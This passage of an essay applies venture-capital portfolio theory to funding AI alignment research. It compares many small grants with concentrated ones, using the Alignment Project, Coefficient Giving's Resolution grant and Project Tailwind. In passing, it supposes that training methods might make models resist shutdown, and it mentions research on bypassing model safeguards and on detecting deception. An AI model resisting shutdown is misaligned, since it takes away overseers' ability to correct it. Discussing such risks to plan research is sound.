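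|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 69% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 11.1% | 81% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 11.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 4.1% | 11.5% | 93% |

Almost 90% of investors with at least 90 companies were in profit, compared with less than half of those with three or fewer, though most of these profits were unrealized. Each additional company was associated with an increase of 0.09 percentage points in the median annual return and 0.069 points in the mean.

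Heavy-tailed returns would produce the rise in the median even if every investor picked at random. Koh and Othman take the rise in the mean as evidence that early-stage returns have an infinite mean, since the average return would otherwise not depend on the number of companies. But they averaged annual returns, not return multiples, and the average annual return can rise with the number of companies even when the mean multiple is finite.

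Suppose each startup is equally likely to return nothing or four times its cost after two years. An investor who backs one startup earns an annual return of either −100% or 100%, which averages zero. An investor who splits the same money between two has a 25% chance of losing everything, a 50% chance of doubling it and a 25% chance of quadrupling it. Those outcomes are annual returns of −100%, 41% and 100%, and their probability-weighted average is 21%. Yet both investors have the same expected payout, twice what they invested. Averaging annual returns exaggerates the benefit of backing more startups because annualizing shrinks large gains more than small ones.

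Koh and Othman acknowledge that good investors may both make more investments and choose better ones, which could also explain the result. Investors who did badly with their first few startups may also have stopped investing, which would leave many poor results among the small portfolios. The study is good evidence that broad portfolios did better on AngelList, but weak evidence that breadth itself raised their expected return.

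### What breadth changes

Suppose a funder divides its budget equally among $n$ projects that it picks at random. If each project's return per dollar, $X$, has a finite mean $\mu$, the expected return on the whole budget is

$$E\left[\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n}{n}\right] = \frac{n\mu}{n} = \mu.$$

Funding more projects picked at random doesn't change the expected return, however heavy the tail is. The projects don't have to succeed or fail independently for this to be true. Othman told Kauffman Fellows that it holds under virtually every distribution except one with an infinite mean.

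Breadth does change the spread of possible results. In this example, each project has an independent 5% chance of returning 40 times its cost and otherwise returns nothing:

| Projects | Expected return | Median return | Chance of no hit | Chance of at least 10 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 2 times | 0 | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | 2 times | 2 times | 36% | 0.3% |
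| 100 | 2 times | 2 times | 0.6% | practically none |

Spreading the money raises the median return and makes total failure much less likely, but it removes the chance of an enormous return. A funder that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer any row, so heavy tails alone are not a reason for it to spread its money. Investors usually do have a reason to diversify, because a venture firm that returns nothing may be unable to raise another fund.

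Even if the mean return is infinite, a portfolio's typical return may rise only slowly as it adds investments. At a tail exponent of 0.9, a large portfolio would need ten times as many investments to raise its typical return by about 30%. The rise eventually stops if returns have a ceiling, as the benefits of alignment research do.

Farina and colleagues simulated venture funds that each made between one and 300 random investments, with returns drawn from a power law they had matched to venture data (tail exponent 1.05). The chance of losing money fell almost to zero above 200 investments. Among 100,000 simulated funds with 100 investments each, none returned less than 0.55 times its capital. Funds with more investments were also more likely to double their money, but the chance of a fivefold or tenfold return hardly changed.

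Capping each investment's return at 50 times its cost changed the best fund size. With the cap, the chance of doubling the fund peaked at about 40 investments and then fell. The average investment returns slightly less than twice its cost under the cap, so a very broad fund will probably end up just short of doubling. A smaller fund's return varies more, which gives it a better chance of doubling.

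Farina and colleagues found that a fund with poor judgement should make as few investments as possible to avoid a loss. By their formula, such a fund's average investment returns about 0.85 times its cost, so if it makes many investments, it is almost certain to lose money. A foundation with poor judgement would have the same problem, although its accounts wouldn't show a loss.

Making many investments also matters less in later rounds than in early ones. According to Othman's 2019 white paper, quoted in Wccftech's *AngelList Research*, more investments can raise the median return in later rounds, but missing a winner there does limited harm. The harm may be even smaller for philanthropists if another funder pays for the project they missed.

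### The odds of at least one success

If each of $n$ independent grants has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of success per grant | Chance that 10 grants all fail | Grants for a 50% chance of a success | Grants for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4 | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 7 | 22 |
| 5% | 60% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 90% | 69 | 230 |

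At a success rate of 1%, a funder needs to make 230 grants to have a 90% chance of at least one success. When successes are rare, this number is roughly 2.3 divided by the success rate.

A funder seldom knows that rate, and overestimating it can make a portfolio much riskier than it looks. Suppose a funder makes 22 grants because it thinks each has a 10% chance of success. If the true figure is 5%, the chance that all of them fail is 32% instead of 10%. If the true figure is 1%, that chance is 80%.

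The table also assumes that the funder can add grants without weakening the others. With a fixed budget, funding 22 projects instead of ten leaves each with less than half as much money. Whether funding more projects is better depends on how much the smaller grants reduce each project's chance of success.

### Telling good projects apart

The case for funding many projects is strongest when a funder picks them at random. A funder that can rank projects will fund its favourites first, so it expects each further grant to do less good than the last. How quickly expected value falls depends on the ex ante spread, which is how much the projects differ in expected value before they are funded. The ex post spread, which is how much their actual results differ, can be far larger, as with lottery tickets, without making it worthwhile to concentrate on a few projects.

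For comparison, the next table uses the differences in $Q$, the personal factor that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists. It shows the average expected citations of papers by the physicists a funder selects, relative to the average for all the physicists. A moderate ranking has scores that correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of $Q$.

| Physicists funded | Perfect ranking by $Q$ | Moderate ranking | Random choice |
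|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Top 50% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Funding the top 10% instead of the top 1% lowers the expected citations per paper by a third if the ranking is perfect, and by about a fifth if it is moderately accurate.

Experts may be poor at ranking research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether people and language models could predict which of two AI research ideas, such as two methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about natural-language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained for the task and given a tool for finding related papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time. Its accuracy on unpublished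 ideas was 63.6%, while standard models did no better than chance.

A funder with that system's accuracy would choose the better idea in about 64 of 100 pairs, instead of 50 by luck. That would be useful, but the funder would still often choose the worse idea. Benchmark results are also easier to predict than a project's effect on AI risk, which also depends on adoption and timing. But telling a very good idea from a very bad one may be easier than choosing between two ideas that both seemed worth trying.

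Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* compared reviewers' ratings of ideas from people and from AI systems before and after researchers carried them out. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI ideas had clearly lost their lead. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, so changes to the ideas themselves can't explain the drop.

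*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) attributes much of the gap between reviewers' scores for proposals and for completed projects to what the reviewers could see. When they had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they found weaknesses they had missed and looked more closely at the experimental design. Funders also judge proposals without seeing results, so they could ask for a small preliminary result before ranking applicants, especially in fields where one takes little time or money to produce.

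Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, used data on more than 15,000 seed investments to test whether managers can put the most money into the best companies they choose. He shuffled the amounts each manager had invested among that manager's companies, and compared the real portfolio with 1,000 shuffled ones. For the 56 managers with enough investments both before and after 2020, success at this in the earlier period had a correlation of −0.12 with success in the later one. The test should have detected a strong skill, though 56 managers may be too few to reveal a weak one.

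Stakes less than half a manager's usual size did best, with average returns 1.17 times those of ordinary stakes. Unusually large stakes did only 1% better than ordinary ones. According to Othman, managers get small stakes when many investors want the same company, so the size of a stake reflects other investors' interest more than the manager's own opinion. These results concern how much to invest in companies already chosen, so they are compatible with Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that partners differ in investment performance. They suggest that equal stakes are a sensible default for a funder with no record of sizing stakes well.

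Even a funder that can't rank good projects needs to exclude bad ones, which is why Othman defends broad investing only among credible deals. AngelList also lists a September 2026 post by him titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*. According to the 2019 white paper, as quoted by OC Startup Council, an investor who promised to fund every new company would attract many that would not otherwise exist and would most likely lose money. A foundation that announced it would fund every alignment proposal could likewise expect many weak proposals that would not otherwise have been written.

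### What more money does for one project

A venture investor who puts ten times as much into a startup at the same share price gets ten times as much back. Grants rarely work like this, because a research team with twice the money may hire less suitable people or start on its second-best idea, and so produce less than twice as much.

Suppose a project's value rises with the square root of its funding. If a funder divides a budget $B$ equally among $n$ equally good projects, the total value is

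$$n\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} = \sqrt{nB}.$$

Four times as many projects then produce twice the value. This is a gain in expected value, unlike the gain from spreading money among random investments. It doesn't depend on heavy tails and would exist even if every project were certain to succeed.

When some projects are more promising than others, the funder should divide the money so that another dollar would do as much good in any one of them as in any other. Under the square-root rule, a project that is twice as promising should get four times as much money, and one that is ten times as promising should get 100 times as much. Most of the budget can therefore go to a few projects if they are much more promising than the rest, although even the weakest should get something.

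That last result is unrealistic, because most projects need a minimum sum to produce anything. A theorist may need only a salary, while a team that trains large models needs engineers and a great deal of computing power. If each project must spend $F$ before it produces anything, the total value under the square-root rule becomes

$$n\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}-F} = \sqrt{n(B-nF)},$$

which is highest when $n = B/(2F)$. With a budget of $10 million and a minimum of $500,000, the funder should back ten projects at $1 million each. With a minimum of $2.5 million, it should back two. Twenty projects at $500,000 each would only cover their basic costs and produce nothing.

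The funder's own time also raises the minimum size of a worthwhile grant. Othman notes that a small investment takes almost as much work as a large one, and the same is probably true of grants if staff study each application properly. If a project needs a large sum to succeed at all, concentrating money on a few projects may be the only useful choice.

### When one success is enough

When the benefits of hits overlap, as when two teams find ways to detect the same kind of deception, a funder cares more about the chance of at least one success than about the expected number of successes.

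Suppose a funder needs only one project to solve a problem, and each project independently has a 10% chance of success. The first grant raises the chance of solving the problem by ten percentage points. The tenth raises it by 3.9 points and the 22nd by 1.1, because one of the earlier projects will probably succeed anyway. The funder should eventually move its money to a different problem, even if the next project on the current one is as good as the last.

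Needing only one success doesn't always favour funding many projects, however. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, so giving all the money to a single team is better if it would raise that team's chance above 65%. The ten projects would sometimes produce several successes, but the extra ones would add nothing here. Funding many projects is better when extra money can't do much for any one team's chances, as when success depends mainly on whether the team's basic idea is right.

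Safety may require solutions to several problems at once. Suppose there are four, and each grant has a 10% chance of solving the one it addresses. With 22 grants for each problem, each has a 90% chance of being solved, but the chance of solving all four is only 66%. To raise that to 90%, the funder needs 35 grants for each problem, or 140 in total. However many projects it funds on each, the funder needs to cover all four problems, because leaving one out would reduce the chance of solving them all to zero unless someone else solved it.

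### Projects that share an assumption

These odds hold only if projects fail for unrelated reasons. If every project depends on the same premise, and that premise has a 50% chance of being true, funding more projects cannot raise the chance of at least one success above 50%.

Suppose each of 22 grants has a 10% chance of success overall, which comes from a 20% chance if its premise is true and none if it is false. The expected number of successes is 2.2 however the premises are related, but the chance of at least one success varies a great deal:

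| Premises behind the 22 grants | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated premise for each grant | 90% |
| The same premise for all 22 | 50% |
| Two unrelated premises, 11 grants on each | 71% |
| Two opposite premises, one of which must be true, 11 grants on each | 91% |

A funder with 22 grants that all depend on one premise would gain almost nothing from another 100. Moving half of the existing grants to the opposite premise would raise its chance of success from 50% to 91%. The best way to broaden such a portfolio may therefore be to support people who think its premise is wrong.

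Splitting grants between a premise and its opposite works only if the two are about equally promising. If the main premise had a 90% chance of being true, a funder that moved half its grants to the opposite premise would give up many expected successes.

Sakamoto and colleagues modelled startups with weaker connections. Spreading the 40 startups across five sectors instead of one lowered the chance of having no unicorn from 32.4% to 29.2%. When the model also included connections through location and type of founder, the chance rose back to 32.5%, because diversifying by sector alone left those connections in place. A safety funder could also back projects on several topics and still find that most of the researchers trained together and share the same assumptions.

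Improving each project's odds also reduces the risk of having no big winner by a smaller proportion when outcomes are connected. In the same model, doubling each startup's chance of becoming a unicorn from 4% to 8% cut the chance of having none from 19.6% to 3.7% when outcomes were independent, but from 33.4% to 14.0% with all the connections included. However, connected projects also tend to succeed together. The single-sector portfolio was slightly more likely than an independent one to have three or more unicorns (23.1% against 21.5%), so an investor who wanted several winners had less reason to avoid it.

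*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, including RLHF, debate between AI systems, and methods that alter a model's internal representations, with seven ways they might fail. For example, a technique might stop working if AI capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, or developers might be unwilling to accept its cost or the loss of performance. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the failures are common to several techniques, though the techniques also differ notably.

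When developers use several techniques at once to protect an AI system, the protection depends partly on whether the techniques fail together. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, the system would still fail 10% of the time, as it would with only one safeguard. A research portfolio has the same weakness if all its projects aim to improve techniques that would fail under the same conditions.

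Dung and Mai therefore recommend that research often prioritize techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if they are less reliable alone. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. If we added a second that fails in only 5% of cases, all of them among that 10%, both would fail in 5% of cases. If we instead added one that fails independently in 30% of cases, both would fail in only 3%. A reviewer who scored the two proposals separately would probably choose the first, even though the second would prevent more joint failures.

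More techniques don't always mean more safeguards, because some can't easily be combined. Dung and Mai point out that debate assumes a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while RLHF usually starts with a model that already has most of its abilities. They still see value in keeping alternatives in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if current training methods turned out to make models resist shutdown, developers would need another method ready to use. A funder that wants such reserves should accept that it may never need some of the projects it pays for.

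Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they stress that nobody can be certain how techniques will behave in new conditions. It gives funders a reason to look for shared assumptions, but it doesn't provide a correlation to use in the formulas.

### Conditions for few or many projects

The case for breadth depends on facts about projects that the shape of the payoff distribution doesn't reveal:

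| Condition | Favours fewer projects | Favours more projects | Evidence for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to recognise hits in advance | Rankings are accurate | Rankings are little better than chance | No direct measure; experts did poorly at comparing AI research ideas |
| Effect of more money on one project | Output rises at least in proportion | Output soon levels off | No general measure; a funder can ask teams what they would do with more |
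| Minimum useful size | Large teams or computing budgets | One or two people can test an idea | Fairly well known, because applicants can list their costs |
| Number of successes needed | One, and more money greatly improves a team's odds | One, and more money hardly improves them; or several different problems need solving | Unknown, because nobody knows what a full solution requires |
| Shared assumptions | Further projects would depend on the same premise | Further projects would depend on different premises | Tentative analysis finds many shared weaknesses, with no measured correlation |
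| Supply of credible projects | Few meet a reasonable standard | Many good ones lack money | Depends on the year and the field, and funders may disagree about the standard |

A funder can usually establish only a project's minimum size before it makes a grant. That size varies widely within alignment research. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, tests took so few resources that it was easier to try 150 methods than to predict which would work best. A project to change how a company trains its largest models may need a big team and years of cooperation. The same funder could reasonably make many small grants for the first kind of work and very few grants for the second.

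A funder would need much longer to learn whether its rankings are accurate. It would have to fund some low-ranked projects as well as high-ranked ones, because a rejected applicant who fails may have failed for lack of money. If the true success rates were 15% for high-ranked projects and 5% for low-ranked ones, the funder would need about 140 grants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Several funders could reach that number sooner by recording their rankings in the same way and sharing the results.

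## Grant size and staged funding in AI safety

A funder can start with many small grants and decide later which projects should get large ones. Venture investors usually finance startups in stages, putting small sums into many companies and then much more into the few that do well. A fund can therefore start with a broad portfolio and still end with most of its money in a handful of companies.

### Paying for a test first

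*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) explains the advantage of staged funding with a project that costs $110. The project has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so an investor who paid for all of it at once would lose $10 on average. The investor could instead start with a test that has a 10% chance of showing that the project's odds of success are one in ten, and otherwise shows that it will fail. After a good result, the project is worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after its cost. A good result comes only a tenth of the time, so testing first is profitable on average if the test costs less than $89.

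Tests are especially useful to investors who can't predict winners. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave startups before first investing in them. The scores' correlation with eventual return multiples was only 0.1, and the best investments had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the failures. The data cover only startups the firm funded, so the partners may have been better at rejecting bad companies than at ranking good ones.

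Investors use each payment to find out something specific, such as whether the technology works or whether anyone will buy the product, and then decide whether to continue. They often bring in a new investor for the next round, so that someone with no part in the earlier decision also judges the company. According to Kerr and colleagues, some of the best venture firms abandon projects more often than almost any other firms.

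Kerr and colleagues also followed American startups that received venture money between 1986 and 1997, and compared them with similar startups that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed two thirds as many as their whole group had. Venture investors probably chose more promising companies to begin with, so staging can't explain all of the difference.

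### Twenty projects or forty

Suppose a safety funder has about $100 million, and each project costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of success. The funder can pay for 20 projects in full and expect two successes. Alternatively, it can give 40 projects $1 million each, then give another $4 million to each one that passes an interim test. Four of the 40 should be projects that would succeed if fully funded. If the test passes all four and a third of the 36 that would fail, 16 projects receive the second grant.

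| Plan | Projects started | Projects paid for in full | Total cost | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full at the start | 20 | 20 | $100m | 2 | $50m |
| Two stages, with a useful test | 40 | 16 | $104m | 4 | $26m |
| Two stages, with 16 picked at random | 40 | 16 | $104m | 1.6 | $65m |

A useful test doubles the number of successes. If the test is worthless, the funder is worse off than it would be without stages, because it spends $24 million on projects it then abandons. But the test doesn't have to be very accurate. If 16 projects always continue, the staged plan breaks even when the test passes 52% of future successes and 39% of failures, compared with 40% of each if the funder picked at random.

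These figures count all successes equally, but the size of each success matters more when tails are heavy. Suppose one of the four successes would be worth 100 units and the other three 10 units each. A test that rejected only the largest would still pass three of the four, and the staged plan would cost exactly $100 million. But it would produce 30 units of value, while the 20 fully funded projects would produce 65 on average. If the best ideas look strange at first, as Graham believes, an early test could easily make this mistake. A funder could reduce this risk by letting staff continue a few projects that failed the test but had a very large best case.

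Staged funding also burdens researchers. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) argues that having to keep justifying their work constantly distracts people and often pushes them toward projects that funders find easy to understand. He favours unconditional grants to people who have already shown what they can do. These resemble the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long appointments, which tolerate failure. In the example, if reapplying for money cut each project's chance of success from 10% to 5%, the staged plan would yield two successes for about $99 million, which is no better than paying in full at the start.

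However, a funder that never stops a failing project may become more timid about what it starts. Kerr and colleagues suggest that this is one reason large companies are better at gradual improvements than at radical inventions. Their managers worry about their careers, and the company can always find a little more money, so weak projects continue. A funder can partly reconcile tolerating failure with stopping weak projects if it doesn't hold a project's failure against the researchers and lets them apply again with another idea.

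Some work is hard to test without a lot of money or time. Venture investors briefly put a lot of money into solar power and biofuels, then mostly withdrew because nobody could tell whether a process would be profitable without building a large plant. Software startups suit them much better because, by industry observers' estimates, the cost of launching one fell from about $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade. In alignment research, someone can try a training method on a small model in an afternoon, but a new theory of how neural networks learn may need years of work before anyone can tell whether it helps.

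### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects, about one application in 13. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million.

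Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. UK AISI chose projects from many fields because it believes that progress on alignment needs several disciplines. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are developing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, for a reason closer to portfolio theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that today's dominant methods may stop working as AI advances, so the field needs "uncorrelated" research that would still matter if those methods failed. OpenAI says the grant gives it no influence over which projects the programme selects. If so, the programme avoids one obvious source of shared assumptions, but all 60 projects still had to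 meet the same criteria. Requiring projects to be feasible and actionable, for instance, could exclude the same kind of strange idea in every field.

Sixty small grants would make a good first stage, since a funder could then give larger sums to the most promising projects, but there may not be a second stage. UK AISI had said that applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. It later said on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A grantee with an exciting result may therefore have to persuade a new funder that knows less about the work.

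### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving took nearly the opposite approach in July 2026, when it gave $160 million to a single new nonprofit called Resolution. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of UK AISI, leads Resolution, and its founders include other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. They joined with Timaeus, a small group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks.

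At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the Alignment Project's £27 million was worth about $36 million. The Resolution grant could have paid for more than four such programmes, or about 265 grants of average size, well over twice the 101 proposals that UK AISI shortlisted. A funder spending the same sum on small grants might therefore have had to find more strong applicants or accept weaker ones.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains why the foundation now makes such large grants and wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Its leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years, which leaves little time for an organisation to grow gradually. They also expect other donors to arrive with a lot of money, and want organisations to be ready to use it well. The foundation says it is limited mainly by staff time, and one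 large grant takes less staff time than hundreds of small ones.

The urgency is a better reason than the conviction. If a technique has to be ready in three years, a funder that spends 18 months testing a small team has used up half the time. High conviction predicted very little at the venture firm that Kerr and colleagues studied. Coefficient Giving may know its grantees better than the firm's partners knew their startups, and Irving has a long record, including early work on RLHF, but a good record doesn't show that the next plan will produce a hit.

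Speed also limits how much a funder can check. Resolution says it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. Resolution will receive $108 million of the grant in any case, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

Those published conditions concern inputs, not research results. They protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff whom Resolution can't find or computers it can't use, but it could still pay for 80 good researchers whose ideas turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, the second payment produced more successes only because it depended on a test of the project's prospects. Testing whether a team has managed to grow would help only if teams that grow quickly also tend to do better research.

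One reason to prefer conditions of this kind is that interim measures of alignment research are weak. A grant that paid out for a certain number of theorems would encourage the researchers to prove easy ones. Resolution also hopes to raise more money from other donors after it has shown that AI systems can speed up alignment research, so results may matter a great deal to its next round of funding even though they don't affect the published terms of this one. The two sides could also have agreed on a few research milestones in advance and asked outside experts to judge them, without making every payment depend on the experts' judgment.

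### The bets inside Resolution

The contrast with the Alignment Project is smaller if we count research programmes instead of grants. Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and lists five areas that interest it:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, such as debate |
| Learning theory | Mathematical accounts of what neural networks learn and when |
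| Heuristic arguments | Estimates of how a model works and how likely it is to do something rare |
| Game theory | How AI systems behave under different rules and incentives |
| Personas | Simple patterns in a model's behaviour, and how training creates them |

The list isn't final, and Resolution will begin with only some of these areas. If it split its funding equally among all five, each would get about $32 million, almost as much as the whole Alignment Project. Each area will have a research director with considerable freedom to hire people and choose projects. Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

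Its founders give several reasons for putting these bets in one organisation. A partial result in one area may fill a gap in another. For example, game theory might show that AI systems would behave safely at the end of debate-based training, but learning theory may be needed to show that training can reach that point. Separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would have few chances to find such combinations if superintelligence arrives in a few years. A large organisation can also share the cost of security, which AI companies may require before they let outsiders use their best models.

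But the bets have more in common than 60 unrelated projects do. They draw on the same leaders and the same hiring effort, and they all rely on AI systems to make theoretical research much faster. The founders say they are not confident that this will work in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will, and that each bet has a 20% chance of success if it does and none if it doesn't. Each bet then has a 10% chance overall, as it would in a separate team whose fate had nothing to do with the others:

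| Five bets | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Separate teams with unrelated premises, 10% each | 41% |
| One organisation with a shared premise, 10% each | 34% |
| One organisation with a shared premise, and cooperation raises each to 15% | 42% |

With these numbers, cooperation has to make each bet about 1.5 times as likely to succeed to offset the shared premise. That is plausible if the areas fill each other's gaps, but there is little evidence either way. The founders' main example is their own experience of UK AISI's team and Timaeus working together. They also chose to build something more concentrated after seeing a broad portfolio from the inside. That is some evidence for concentration, though founders have an obvious interest in a large grant to their own organisation.

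A single organisation can move people from a failing area to a promising one without waiting for another grant, so Resolution could in principle stage its own funding. But Irving would have to shut down programmes run by close colleagues, which is the kind of decision that Kerr et al. say large organisations find hard.

Resolution also competes for a limited supply of experienced researchers, and its founders admit they may worsen the shortage. They don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. If Resolution recruits someone who would otherwise have led a good small project, losing that project reduces the grant's counterfactual value. The base grant includes a small budget for research outside Resolution, which could offset a little of this loss.

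Resolution is itself one of Coefficient Giving's many bets. The foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, of which Resolution would be at most 16%. Its 2026 grants also included more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

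### Project Tailwind and the choice of judges

Coefficient Giving uses something closer to venture stages in Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach over 9 to 18 months |
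| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Create a large organisation with an outstanding team, or expand one with a strong record |

One $200 million grant costs as much as 100 of the largest pre-seed grants, so the foundation can afford to test many ideas before it commits to one. Founders whose work goes well can apply for seed money after three months, so staging is less of a drawback when time is short. The foundation also wants to attract people who wouldn't otherwise apply. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* mentions talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

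A new organisation with an exceptional team can go straight to the largest grants, as Resolution did in effect. The stages therefore limit the foundation's grants only when its staff have doubts. Tailwind also tells founders that they will have "limited feedback loops", because a nonprofit has no rising revenue to show that its work is useful. Whether a project moves to the next stage will often depend on somebody's judgement, so it matters who decides.

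At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is close to the champion rule that venture firms use for seed investments. At later stages, those firms mostly want wider agreement and often require a new outside investor to put in money. Resolution began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. If the foundation's staff also decide on the next grant, they will be judging their own earlier decision, and may find it hard to conclude that $160 million went to the wrong people.

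The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, asks several recommenders to assess applications independently. This can catch projects that any one of them would miss. If each of three recommenders spots 30% of the good projects, and their choices are unrelated, together they will spot about 66%. If they all rely on the same rules of thumb, they will still spot only 30%.

thezvi, who has been a recommender in three rounds, gives reasons to expect something between the two. He had so little time that he couldn't investigate every promising application seriously, and had to use rules of thumb. He also set aside training programmes and other indirect work because he expected the other recommenders to favour them. Such a division of labour broadens the portfolio if the guess is right. If several recommenders make the same guess, nobody may look closely at that work.

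In 2021 he struggled to find applications worth funding, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, and many of the organisations behind them were growing too large for it. A fund that makes the first grant to a successful organisation may therefore need a larger funder to make the next grant.

### Money that depends on AI companies

Staged funding works only if the money for later stages arrives. Kerr and colleagues call the danger that it won't "financing risk". Even a sound company can fail if it needs cash when investors have none to spare. Larger payments at the start reduce this risk, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that such payments also make staging less valuable, because the investor can no longer withhold that money after a bad result. This trade-off is worst for the most experimental projects, because they gain the most from being tested in stages.

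A growing part of AI safety funding may depend on the share prices of AI companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Most of that would probably go to other causes, but a fortieth of it would equal the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI companies as becoming a "derivative" of their valuations.

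Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the value of that promise at $112 billion at the listing price. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put it at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation.

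The price then moved a great deal in two weeks, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* recorded. These are the corresponding values of the founders' promise, if it rises and falls in proportion:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 3 December, record high | $122.18 | $165 billion |

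The low and the high differ by $65 billion, about 65 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year. Charities can't spend any of this money yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and a promise to give doesn't commit the donor to a date or to particular causes.

Having several donors is less of a safeguard if they all hold similar shares. According to KSL, charities connected with effective altruism learned not to rely on one funder after Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main backers, went to prison for fraud. But Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* describes Anthropic as a proxy for the sector, and when Anthropic's shares fell on 20 November, those of Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft fell too. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz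 and Tuna, have some of the same exposure. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and the two moved an early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025.

In the two-stage example, suppose the funder spends $40 million on the first stage and keeps the other $64 million in AI shares. If the shares halve in value before the second stage, it can afford only eight of the 16 projects that passed the test and should expect two successes instead of four, the same as if it had paid for 20 projects in full at the start. A funder can avoid this by selling enough shares before the first stage to cover the second. It can then promise the money but release it only after a good result, so the researchers' funding doesn't depend on the stock market and the funder can still stop. Donors who are not yet allowed to sell their shares can't do this.

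One advantage of depending on AI companies' shares is that both their value and the need for safety research may rise if AI progress is rapid. If progress stalls, the shares will probably fall, but the research will also be less urgent. Plentiful money may also help unusual ideas get started. Kerr and colleagues report that companies first funded in booming markets failed more often, but that the successful ones were worth more when they were sold or listed.

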